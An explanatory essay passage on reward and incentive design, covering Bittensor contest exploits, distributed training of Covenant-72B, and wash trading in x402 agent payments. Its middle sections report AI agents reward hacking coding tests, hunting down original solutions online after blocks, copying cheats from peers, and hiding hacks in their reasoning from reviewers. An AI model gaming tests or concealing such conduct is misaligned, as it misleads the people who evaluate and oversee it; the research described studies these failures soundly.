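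In one recent ORO race, the top program received about 93% of the miners' tokens, so a lucky score can be worth a lot. Races originally had 30 problems. In a race of that size, a program that solves 60% on average will typically score about nine points above or below that. If someone entered ten equally good programs under different names and their luck were independent, the best would score about 14 points above average. ORO later doubled the number of problems and began ranking programs on three races combined, which would reduce this advantage to less than six points. It also checks submissions for near-copies.

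If a subnet's owner doesn't act against an exploit, validators can put pressure on them. In *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*, Crucible Labs, a validator that is also an investor in ORO, describes its procedure. Once an owner confirms an exploit, Crucible Labs expects them to close the subnet to new registrations until they have fixed and documented the problem. Closing it stops payments to everyone in the subnet, including honest miners. If an owner dismisses good evidence, Crucible Labs withdraws its support.

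### What stake and performance predict

Lui and Sun examined 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. For each subnet, they calculated the correlations between participants' stake, performance and rewards. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
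|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. A link between stake and reward is expected for validators, because the formula pays them in proportion to their stake. The link is more surprising for miners, since a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula Lui and Sun give for miners' rewards. One possible explanation is that successful miners leave their earnings staked. Higher rewards would then be causing larger stakes, and the correlation would not mean that miners can buy higher pay.

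The performance figures are also hard to interpret because they don't come from an independent test. A miner's "performance" is a trust score that reflects how much validators agree about its work, and a validator's is how closely it matches the consensus. Carl would do very well on the second measure. Lui and Sun suggest paying validators more for agreeing with the consensus, partly to discourage copying, but this would probably encourage copying.

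A contest can reward quality and still show a weak correlation between performance and reward. Suppose 100 miners have evenly spaced scores, every score is exactly right, and the best miner takes the whole reward. The correlation between score and reward is only 0.17, because the other 99 miners all receive nothing despite their different scores. Many of the low correlations for miners could come from subnets that paid only a few winners. To find out whether better work earned more, researchers would need to test the miners' work themselves and compare the results with what each subnet's payment rule was meant to do.

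More worryingly, the richest 1% of addresses held about 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and in more than half of the subnets fewer than 1% of addresses held a majority. Since validators with half the stake set the ceilings, a few owners could have decided who got paid. The data don't show that they did. The data also end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Both researchers work for FLock.io, which develops its own decentralised AI platform.

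### Scoring updates to a shared model

The most productive of the well-documented Bittensor contests pay miners to improve a single shared model. A language model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of a text, a quantity called the loss, and changes the parameters to reduce it. Many computers can share this work by each calculating changes from different texts and then combining the changes.

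Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that lets anyone contribute such changes for pay. A validator applies a scaled-down version of a miner's update Δ to the current parameters θ and measures how much the loss *L* falls on a random sample of text *D*:

score = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*)

The factor β sets the scale. A harmful update gets a negative score. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so each round the validator uses them only to rank a few miners against one another, and it keeps a running rating for each miner, like a chess rating.

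This alone wouldn't stop copying, because a copied update reduces the loss as much as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each miner its own text in every round. The validator checks whether the update helps more on the assigned text than on random text, as it should if the miner trained on the assigned text. It records +1 if so and −1 if not, and keeps a running average, μ. If a miner's updates pass in 80% of rounds, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier's update was trained on somebody else's text, so it passes about half the time and μ drifts towards zero. The same happens to a miner who uploads one update under several names.

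The miner's final score is its rating multiplied by μ, so a copier with an excellent rating still gets a final score near zero. A miner might get around this by adding a little training on its own text to a copied update, although the short upload window leaves little time to do so.

Gauntlet squares miners' final scores before dividing the reward, to encourage someone with ten processors to enter one strong miner instead of ten weak ones.

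Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. On three standard tests, it scored within half a percentage point of a model they trained conventionally. In the first half of the run, the loss fell faster per round than in the conventional run, which suggests that miners seeking higher scores were processing more text than the supplied program required. This extra work also served the designers' goals.

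### Covenant-72B

The much larger Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it has 72 billion parameters and that miners trained it on about 1.1 trillion text fragments over ordinary internet connections. At least 70 miners contributed at some point. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. The system kept more miners active than it needed so that it could replace any who dropped out, so the unused updates weren't necessarily attempts to cheat.

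The table compares the finished model's percentage accuracy with that of three other models. Companies or research groups trained two of them in data centres, and approved volunteers trained the third, INTELLECT-1, over the internet.

| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion |
| Text fragments | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
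| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, so it was far behind the best models of its own time. Still, paid strangers produced a large, working model. The comparison can't show how much the reward rule contributed, because the models also differed in their training text and methods. But any cheating the checks missed didn't ruin the model.

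Gauntlet has weaknesses that a good final score wouldn't reveal. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a miner could do damage in ways the scoring doesn't detect, or with a single bad update before its rating falls. To limit the second risk, the system rescales updates so that no miner can dominate a round with a very large one. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest stake also chose which miners' updates everyone used, so training depended on that validator's honesty.

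Another subnet has tried checking the work itself. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) explains that the subnet used to give the whole reward to whoever trained the best model, which encouraged miners to hoard models. In the new design, miners train parts of one model together, and the subnet pays a fixed amount for each unit of work. Validators repeat some of a miner's calculations without the miner knowing when. This makes skipping the work risky, but it also prevents a miner from using a better training method, because the results would no longer match the validators'.

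### Stored answers and fresh tests

Copying validators and ORO's early miners both submitted answers that somebody had already worked out. If it costs *s* to find and store an answer, and the contest accepts it *t* times, each use costs *s*/*t*. A miner who paid someone $2 to solve each of 30 public problems would spend $60 once and could use the answers until the test changed. In a race with new problems every day, those stored answers would be useless. In Gauntlet, the model's parameters change every round as well as the text, so an old update soon loses its value.

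Fresh tests aren't enough if they measure the wrong thing, as ORO found when fixed search code won on hidden problems. Gauntlet's score is close to its aim, because an update that reduces the loss on new text usually improves the model, however the miner produced it. The main remaining shortcut is to take someone else's update. ORO had no equally direct way to measure whether a record would make good training data, and Bittensor has no such way to measure whether a validator has done any testing.

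The participants also differed. Each Covenant-72B miner needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre processors, whereas anyone with a modest budget could write a program for ORO. Some of Gauntlet's success may therefore be due to who could afford to take part.

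## Which lessons carry over to training several AI agents

People found the exploits in airdrops, Axie Infinity and Bittensor, even when software carried them out. In a July 2016 essay, Vitalik Buterin argued that designers of such systems and AI safety researchers face essentially the same problem. Both try to govern something complex and intelligent with a simple rule that is hard to change once in place.

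Buterin's AI example was a powerful system that is told to cure cancer and does so by killing everyone. His blockchain example was The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. Its developers had included a function that let investors leave with their share of the money, and a few weeks before the essay, somebody had used it to take far more than their share. Buterin thought each field could borrow remedies from the other, such as a compulsory delay before any important action to give people time to stop it.

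One objection to Buterin's comparison is that trainers can make an AI system's objective as elaborate as they like and revise it every week. A defender of Buterin could reply that the people in charge are the simple part, at least next to a superintelligence. But that reply is about human abilities rather than reward rules, and it applies to future systems more than to the agents that companies train now. Token rules are also less rigid than the comparison suggests. Sky Mavis changed Axie's rewards repeatedly, and the economy still failed.

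The essay doesn't consider what difference it makes to have many agents. A more exact argument for multi-agent reward design has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers pay for a measure that differs from their aim.
2. The optimizers they pay search widely for ways to raise the measure.
3. A population of optimizers finds exploits and spreads them faster than a single optimizer does.
4. Therefore, a reward rule that fails with people will also fail with trained agents.

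### Paying for the wrong thing

AI training offers plenty of evidence for premise 1. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found that a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen 20% over a weekend to about 64%. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from real projects. The score would have put the model at the top of the public ranking, above much larger models, but its scores on other tests had not jumped. Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that each task included the project's full history, and the model was looking up the fix that human programmers had later made.

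After the team removed the later history from the tasks, they found agents looking for the original projects on GitHub, where many programmers publish their code. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and sites that distribute finished software. Some of these attempts failed, but the team concluded that no change to the test could stop them all, because many tasks need internet access. The team also added an instruction not to copy solutions, which reduced the cheating but did not end it.

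Some cases were hard to classify. In one task, an agent found a program that solved a similar problem and used it for inspiration, which good programmers do all the time. The US standards agency NIST judges such cases by what the evaluator intended, so it counts a solution that defeats the purpose of the test as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule. By the same standard, Dan gamed Cardtable's airdrop. NIST also describes a study in which researchers made tasks in common tests impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

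### Do trained agents look for exploits?

Dan wanted money, guessed the rule and worked out an easy way to satisfy it. A program trained by reinforcement learning may do none of these things. Training makes actions that preceded a high reward more likely, and the resulting policy need not contain any representation of the reward. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles didn't have to know that it was collecting points. It could also learn only tricks that it happened to try, whereas Dan could work one out by reasoning.

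Agents without such understanding can still find exploits. In *The AI Economist* (2020), simulated workers learned to earn and trade while a planner program learned to set taxes. It set a new tax schedule at the start of each of ten periods. Some schedules charged lower rates on higher incomes, and the workers learned to alternate between periods of high and low income.

For example, suppose a tax takes 50% of the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% of the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 50 + 20 = 70. The tax therefore rewards workers for concentrating their income in few periods, much as Cardtable's square-root rule rewarded people for spreading activity over many addresses.

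In *The AI Economist* (2021), a later version of the study, the planner beat a standard tax formula from economics despite the gaming, by over 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten, measured by equality multiplied by productivity. But the planner can observe equality and productivity exactly in a simulation, so its reward was based directly on its aim, which was not possible for Cardtable.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *SquirRL*, used reinforcement learning to look for exploits, starting with Bitcoin. Bitcoin pays participants called miners for adding blocks of transactions to its ledger. In an attack called selfish mining, a miner keeps a new block secret and publishes it when doing so will waste the most work by others. An agent trained in a simulation of Bitcoin rediscovered the best known version of this attack.

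They then tried a simplified version of Casper FFG, a proposed system in which participants vote to make parts of Ethereum's ledger final. Earlier research had shown that honest voting, considered alone, was an equilibrium. The agent found that someone who combined voting with selfish mining could raise their rewards by up to 30%. In both experiments the researchers had chosen the actions available to the agent, but nobody had shown it the Casper attack.

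Language models start with far more knowledge, which makes them more like farmers. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models on difficult programming problems and rewarded them when their code passed an automatic test. The test software had known weaknesses. For example, a program could end the test early with a signal that meant success. Before the reward training, the researchers had the models learn from documents about the software, including these weaknesses. All four models began to exploit the weaknesses.

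Models that had only studied the documents, or only received the reward, later passed almost no exploits to other agents. In a separate version, the researchers used the model's instructions instead of the documents to describe the weaknesses. When they forbade the model to use those weaknesses, reward hacking still appeared, but later and less often.

Models can also respond to a rule without any training on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated.

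Vaid then told lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams, didn't see that sentence and had no earlier work to look at. The agents earned nothing from acceptance, and their parameters didn't change. Many still produced what they had read the system would accept, whether or not they wanted anything in the way Dan wanted money.

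Premise 2 therefore holds better for language models than for simpler learning programs, which have to find an exploit by chance. But a simple program can make millions of attempts in a simulation, without risk or fees.

### Many agents or many attempts

Premise 3 makes one claim about finding exploits and another about spreading them, and the first is weaker. A crowd of 5,000 independent searchers will almost certainly find a flaw that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding, but a single agent that makes 5,000 independent attempts is just as likely to find it. In a token economy, that much searching takes many people because each has limited time, whereas a trainer can face the same amount from one agent.

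Several agents may also add less than you would expect from their number. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started working on a game simultaneously. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate working copy of the code, and 18 chose the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a few jobs. They all began submitting requests many times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

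Suppose 5,000 agents are perfect copies that always act identically, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they exploit a flaw. On average, five agents exploit it, the same as if each searched independently with those odds. But with identical copies, there is a 99.9% chance that none does and a 0.1% chance that all 5,000 do. Real copies differ somewhat, because they see different things and their choices are partly random. When copies are more alike, a trainer can learn more by testing one of them, but more of them are likely to use any exploit the test misses.

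Vaid's results also show no evidence that large teams find exploits more readily. When agents had no earlier work to look at, none of 155 cheated in teams of seven, and two of 159 cheated in teams of 256.

### How exploits spread between agents

The evidence that exploits spread is much stronger. In Vaid's teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Only 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it showed a cheat that the system had accepted. They all wrote their own code, so they copied the idea rather than the text.

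Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 172 agents then saw the cheats, and 59 of them cheated anyway. People and agents can still learn how to cheat from a record of rejected cheats. Airdrop farmers can likewise study public lists of disqualified addresses to see what got others caught.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12%. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so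 the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

These rates don't tell us how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because honest code could never pass the faulty test. Hu and colleagues used problems that agents could solve, and derived a condition for an exploit to spread. Each new agent sees *k* programs that passed the test. If exactly one is a hack, the agent copies it successfully with probability *θ*. If none is, the agent passes honestly with probability *u*. While hacks are rare, their share of passing programs is multiplied in each round by

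*R* = *kθ*/*u*

Suppose 1% of passing programs are hacks and each agent sees five programs, so it has about a 5% chance of seeing a hack. If an agent that sees a hack copies it successfully one time in ten, about 0.5% of all attempts are successful hacks. When honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, hacks make up about 0.6% of passing programs and gradually die out. When honest attempts succeed only 25% of the time, hacks make up about 2%, and their share doubles each round.

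The experiments broadly fit this. Hu and colleagues passed programs along a chain of agents, each of which saw only the previous one's successes. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally crowded out the hacks. On problems the agents often failed, hacks persisted in several chains, and in one chain of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro they became more common. Justifications for the hack in that chain's code comments also became more frequent and more persuasive.

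A model's resistance to hacks in one setting is poor evidence of how it will behave in another. After seeing ten examples of one type of hack, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its submissions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used it in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 failed the test and got another chance, it used a hack about 25% of the time. In Vaid's experiments, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times, while every OpenAI model copied cheats.

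Hu and colleagues found that exploits can gain influence even when nobody copies them. They asked various models to assign tasks to one of four coding agents based on the agents' past results and costs. Several models chose one agent more often after it had learned to hack the test, which raised its pass rate without improving its code.

A larger population can also make an exploit less attractive. In simulations by Hou and colleagues, selfish mining seemed unprofitable once three or more miners tried to outwit one another, though they stress that this is not a proof. The result fits the model of a shared reward pool, in which each additional wash trader lowered the profits of the rest. But an agent that cheats on a programming test doesn't usually reduce the score available to others, so this kind of competition doesn't discourage cheating there.

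### Powers that token issuers lack

Trainers can undo much of what goes wrong. Poolside could discard its model's new score and resume from an earlier version, while Sky Mavis could not take back tokens that players had sold. Vaid's experiments suggest that even a simple reset helps. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Such a reset would not remove a habit that training had built into the model's parameters.

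Trainers can also inspect what an agent did and, to some extent, its written reasoning. In Hu and colleagues' study, two of the models concealed or disguised about 30% of their hacks in their reasoning, and the other two did so for nearly all of theirs, although nobody had rewarded concealment. Separate AI reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions, and they let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the test.

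The number of agents in training is usually fixed. An agent can't open a second account to collect its reward twice or leave for a better offer. An exception is a team in which one agent, the orchestrator, can create others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, warns that if trainers give a bonus for working in parallel, the orchestrator may create helpers that do nothing useful, which closely resembles Dan's 40 addresses.

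The survey's main example is Kimi K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot that can use up to 100 helpers. Its orchestrator's reward is

*r* = *r*(task) + *λ*₁*r*(parallel) + *λ*₂*r*(finish)

The second term rewards dividing up the work, and the third gives a reward when helpers finish what they were given. Without the second, an orchestrator that has never tried using helpers might not discover that they are useful. Moonshot reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the task reward counts. Farmers leave when an airdrop ends, but the orchestrator keeps learning from the task reward after the bonuses are gone. The survey found no theory of how quickly to withdraw such bonuses, and Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to repeat the training.

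A training reward also has no market price. Many training methods do compare each attempt with others at the same task, so a high score counts for less when every attempt scores highly. But old scores don't reduce the value of new ones, whereas Axie's SLP piled up and reduced the value of newly earned tokens. Trainers can also subtract points from any agent without holding a deposit, which makes potential-based shaping practical.

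Their most unusual power is to change what the agents want, which Cardtable can't do to Dan. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts can't cover every situation, no set of rules can always bring self-interested agents to the best joint result. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can reach it. Huang and colleagues tried to produce such agents by instructing them to maximise that welfare. Instructions may not be enough, though, since every agent that cheated in Vaid's experiments had been told not to.

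### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

A team of agents often receives one reward for its joint result, which can leave an agent with little reason to contribute. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined a system in which one agent planned and another reasoned through the steps. After training, the reasoning agent often produced blank text and left the work to its partner.

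Rewarding agents for their own output creates other problems. Suppose three agents search a program for bugs, and the team's score is the number of different bugs they report. Agent A reports bugs 1, 2 and 3, agent B reports 2 and 3, and agent C reports 4. If each agent is rewarded for the number of bugs it reports, B gets twice C's reward, although B has added nothing to the team's list.

A difference reward pays each agent the team's score minus what the score would have been without it. Colby, Curran and Tumer (2015), in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information*, write it as

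*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ + *c*ᵢ)

Here *G* is the team's score, *z* is what all the agents do, and *z*₋ᵢ is what all the agents except *i* do. The term *c*ᵢ is whatever replaces agent *i*, such as a default action or nothing. In the table, *c*ᵢ is nothing.

| Agent | Bugs reported | Shared reward | Own count | Score without the agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
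| B | 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If B moves to an unexplored part of the program and finds only bug 5, its own count falls from 2 to 1, but the team's score rises from 4 to 5 and B's difference reward rises from 0 to 1. Because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what B does, any change in B's behaviour alters its difference reward by exactly as much as it alters the team's score.

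The shared reward would also have risen by one, but B might not have noticed. Suppose 100 agents search separate parts of a large program, and each agent's count typically varies by about three bugs. The total varies by about 30, which hides the effect of one agent finding two more than usual. The difference reward subtracts the bugs found by other agents, so each agent is rewarded only for its own. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer called one version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

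Colby and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 agents that each chose one of ten nights to visit a bar. Each night was best with ten visitors, so the agents had to avoid crowding the good nights. Difference rewards produced results almost ten times better than a shared reward did. Agents that could only estimate what the score would have been without them did nearly as well, though they learned more slowly.

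The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which is available to token designers, is closely related to this method because an honest bidder's gain equals his difference reward. The bidder who posed as two people raised his gain from 2 to 4, because each identity made a difference of 2. Difference rewards therefore depend on knowing who the agents are. Trainers usually have this information, but Cardtable does not.

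### Where difference rewards fall short

Designers need to know what would have happened without the agent. For the bugs, they can cross the agent's reports off the list. When agents build on one another's work, designers have to rerun part of the task without that agent. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points out that if trainers remove one agent's findings, the agent that writes the final report faces a situation it has not trained for. The reward then partly measures how well that agent handles the missing findings.

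*The Trace Is the State* (2026) offers a way around this when the written record contains everything that matters to the team. Designers can return to an earlier point in the record, replace one message and let the agents continue from there, whereas nobody could rerun a month of trading at Cardtable with one player replaced.

The gains for language models have been modest so far. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in which one thought about a mathematics problem and the other answered it. They rewarded the thinker for how much better the pair did than the answering agent did alone. With one training method, all four models scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on the main test with this reward than with a shared one. Results on other tests were mixed. On one, accuracy rose from 25% to 35%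 for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. Rewarding the thinker this way also used more computing, so the comparison slightly favours it.

The benefit may be larger in bigger teams. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) found that nine agents learned faster with this type of reward than with a shared one, but found no clear advantage with three agents.

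Ben-Gal and Tong also analysed contests that reward only the winner. Suppose a program picks between two agents' answers, choosing the first agent's 80% of the time, and the chosen agent earns 1 if its answer is correct. If both answers are correct, removing the first agent would not change the team's result. Yet that agent earns 0.8 on average, all of which would otherwise go to the second agent. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such a rule gives agents an incentive to take rewards from one another as well as to improve the result. ORO's shopping contest on Bittensor, where one program can take nearly the whole reward, gives entrants a similar incentive.

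Agents that duplicate each other's work create a different problem. A and B both found bugs 2 and 3, so neither earns anything for them. Each agent's reward correctly reflects that the team would still find both bugs if that agent alone stopped looking, but not that the team would lose them if both agents stopped. Teams of copies of one model are especially likely to have this problem.

Above all, a difference reward can't correct a bad measure. If C invents a bug and the automatic check accepts it, the team's score and C's reward both rise by one. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewards of this type push an agent in the same direction on average as a shared reward, with less noise if they are designed well. So if the shared reward encourages cheating, agents may learn to cheat faster with a difference reward.

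### Sorting the lessons

Rules that fail with people won't necessarily fail with trained agents. Axie's token lost its value mainly because the game issued more tokens than people wanted, which couldn't happen to a training reward. Problems with how the reward is measured carry over most directly. Others carry over only if the agents can copy, compete or multiply as token farmers can.

| Lesson from token economies | Does it carry over? | Reason or condition |
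|---|---|---|
| Participants raise the measure without serving the aim | Yes | Models do this in both training and testing |
| A loop that pays more than it costs invites endless repetition | Yes | Reinforcement learning agents have learned such loops |
| Closing one exploit often leads to another | Yes | Poolside's fixes exposed further ways to look up answers |
| Exploits spread by imitation | Under conditions | Agents see one another's successes, and honest success is rare enough |
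| More participants find more flaws | Under conditions | Their attempts differ, and one agent could not make as many |
| Paying per identity invites false identities | Under conditions | Agents can create other agents that count towards the reward |
| Competition reduces the profit from an exploit | Under conditions | Agents compete for a limited reward |
| Participants leave when rewards stop | No | Trainers decide which agents take part |
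| Issuing too much makes the reward worthless | No | Nobody has to buy a training reward |
| Deterring cheats requires deposits that honest newcomers may not afford | No | Trainers can subtract points from any agent |

The last three answers apply only to training. An agent that trades with real money earns something that can lose value, and its owner can move the agent to another market at any time.

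## AI agents in markets: what has been measured

AI agents already buy services and collect ratings on public blockchains, and researchers have found wash trading and Sybils there too. These exploits may have been devised by a person running a script (as Dan did), a person directing an AI agent, or an agent that found the exploit by itself while doing an ordinary task.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model by its loop, which Dan's script lacked. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats, so it can change its approach when something fails.

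### Paying by the request

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for web services one request at a time. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a code that web engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Suppose a program asks a server for a list of card prices. The server replies with the code and a price, such as one cent. The program signs a payment authorization and repeats the request. A business called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. Nearly all payments use USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar.

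Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, developed the x402 payment protocol and launched it in May 2025. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine describes sales teams that direct AI agents to buy business data through x402 for pennies per request, which is how its designers intended it to be used. But the protocol doesn't require an agent. Hodge points out in *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) that any script can send the same requests and leave an identical record.

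### How much money moved

Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that AI agents had made $24 million in payments over 30 days, a figure from the website of the payment protocol x402 (MEXC's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* dates the report to 7 March). Levine, a partner at the crypto investor a16z crypto, found about $3 million for the same 30 days in blockchain data from the analytics firm Allium, but doesn't explain the difference. Another firm, Artemis, removed suspected wash trades and got $1.6 million.

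Artemis flags addresses that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money around in circles. The research firm Four Pillars reports that Artemis's filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps the exact rules secret to stop projects from evading them, so outsiders can't check the results.

Three studies cover longer periods. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports research Visa commissioned and carried out with Artemis, and excludes activity identified as wash trading or testing. The second study is by Hodge of TRM Labs, a company that analyses blockchain activity. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines every payment that could be identified on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 activity.

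| | Period | Blockchains | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | Not given | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | $44.1 million | $12.8 million to $20.3 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |

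The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026) dates the full report to 15 July, when Visa's figures were nearly three months old. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher total from an analysis by the same two companies, with about 90% of the spending coming from roughly 4,000 wallets.

### Why the estimates differ

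Some of the variation comes from the different periods and blockchains, and some from how researchers decide which payments count as x402. The exchange between program and server happens off the blockchain, so on the blockchain the payment looks like any other USDC transfer made with a signed authorization. Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million such transfers on Base, worth $772 million. When they kept only those submitted by 30 known x402 facilitators, 136.7 million remained, worth $44.1 million. The restriction removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of the money, so a dollar total depends heavily on the list of facilitators.

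The unfiltered totals agree fairly well when researchers use such a list. Ling and colleagues also counted $9.0 million on Solana, which brings their total to $53.2 million, slightly more than Hodge found on three blockchains over a longer period. The two lists or counting rules must therefore differ somewhat.

The larger disagreement is about what to remove. Hodge removes self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. These rules would exclude an honest new shop with eight customers, but would accept a shop whose only customer was Dan if he paid from his 40 addresses.

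Ling and colleagues instead trace where the money in each payment came from and where it went next. They group addresses that share an unusual source of funds or show other signs of a connection, and check whether payments leave the group. A payment is "fictitious" if an address pays itself or the money stays in a completely closed loop. It is "internal" if payer and recipient belong to the same group but some money leaves that group. The remaining payments are "unattributed".

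| | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | 29.1% |

The earlier table's upper estimate of $20.3 million includes internal payments, and its lower estimate of $12.8 million excludes them. Only $187,861 of the unattributed money can be shown to have reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. Ling and colleagues use this as the lower limit for independent trade, but the true figure could be lower because, as they acknowledge, a payer and a seller may be connected even if their method finds no link.

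### The difficult middle category

The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. Its funder gave 337 addresses $40 or $50 each, and these made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and sent $408,848, or 98%, back to the funder.

This pattern could come from wash trading or from a legitimate company that runs AI agents for customers. Such a company might hold all their wallets, fund them from one account and collect the payments at one address. Customers would pay the company separately, perhaps by card, so the blockchain would show only its internal bookkeeping. Ling and colleagues therefore don't call these payments fake, but they argue that the payments can't count as millions of independent purchases, just as a card processor's internal transfers aren't sales.

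Four Pillars had the same difficulty on Polygon. On 18 January 2026, 30 new addresses began making almost equal numbers of payments each day. They made about 1.93 million of the 2.10 million x402 payments that Four Pillars counted in two weeks, nearly all of them for one cent and to the same recipient. They almost stopped around 1 February. The recipient handled payments for AISA, a platform where AI agents pay to collect data from sites such as X. The operator of lnpay calls its product the "AIsa Payment Gateway", so the same business may be behind both patterns.

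Artemis's filter classed about 2.2 million Polygon payments from those two weeks as real. That is slightly more than Four Pillars found in total, so the filter must have accepted most of the payments from the 30 addresses. Those payments may have been real purchases of data, but Ling and colleagues would probably have classed them as internal if they had found a common funder.

### What there was to gain

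Public indexes such as x402scan rank services by the number of completed payments. Promoters of several tokens also cite the protocol's growth as a reason to buy them. Because facilitators paid the network fees, raising the payment count was cheap.

Suppose Dan opens a shop that sells card prices for one cent per request, and sends it a million requests from his own addresses. The $10,000 in payments returns to him, so he needs only a small part of it at any one time. Ling and colleagues' two estimates of network fees on Base work out at about 0.10 and 0.26 cents per payment, so the facilitator would spend about $1,000 to $2,600. Dan would spend almost nothing and his shop would rise in the rankings, which makes this the profitable loop from the wash-trading model.

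The operator of lnpay lost at most $6,917 on its 31.6 million payments, because the rest of the money returned to the funder. If it had also paid the network fees, it would have lost another $33,000 to $82,000.

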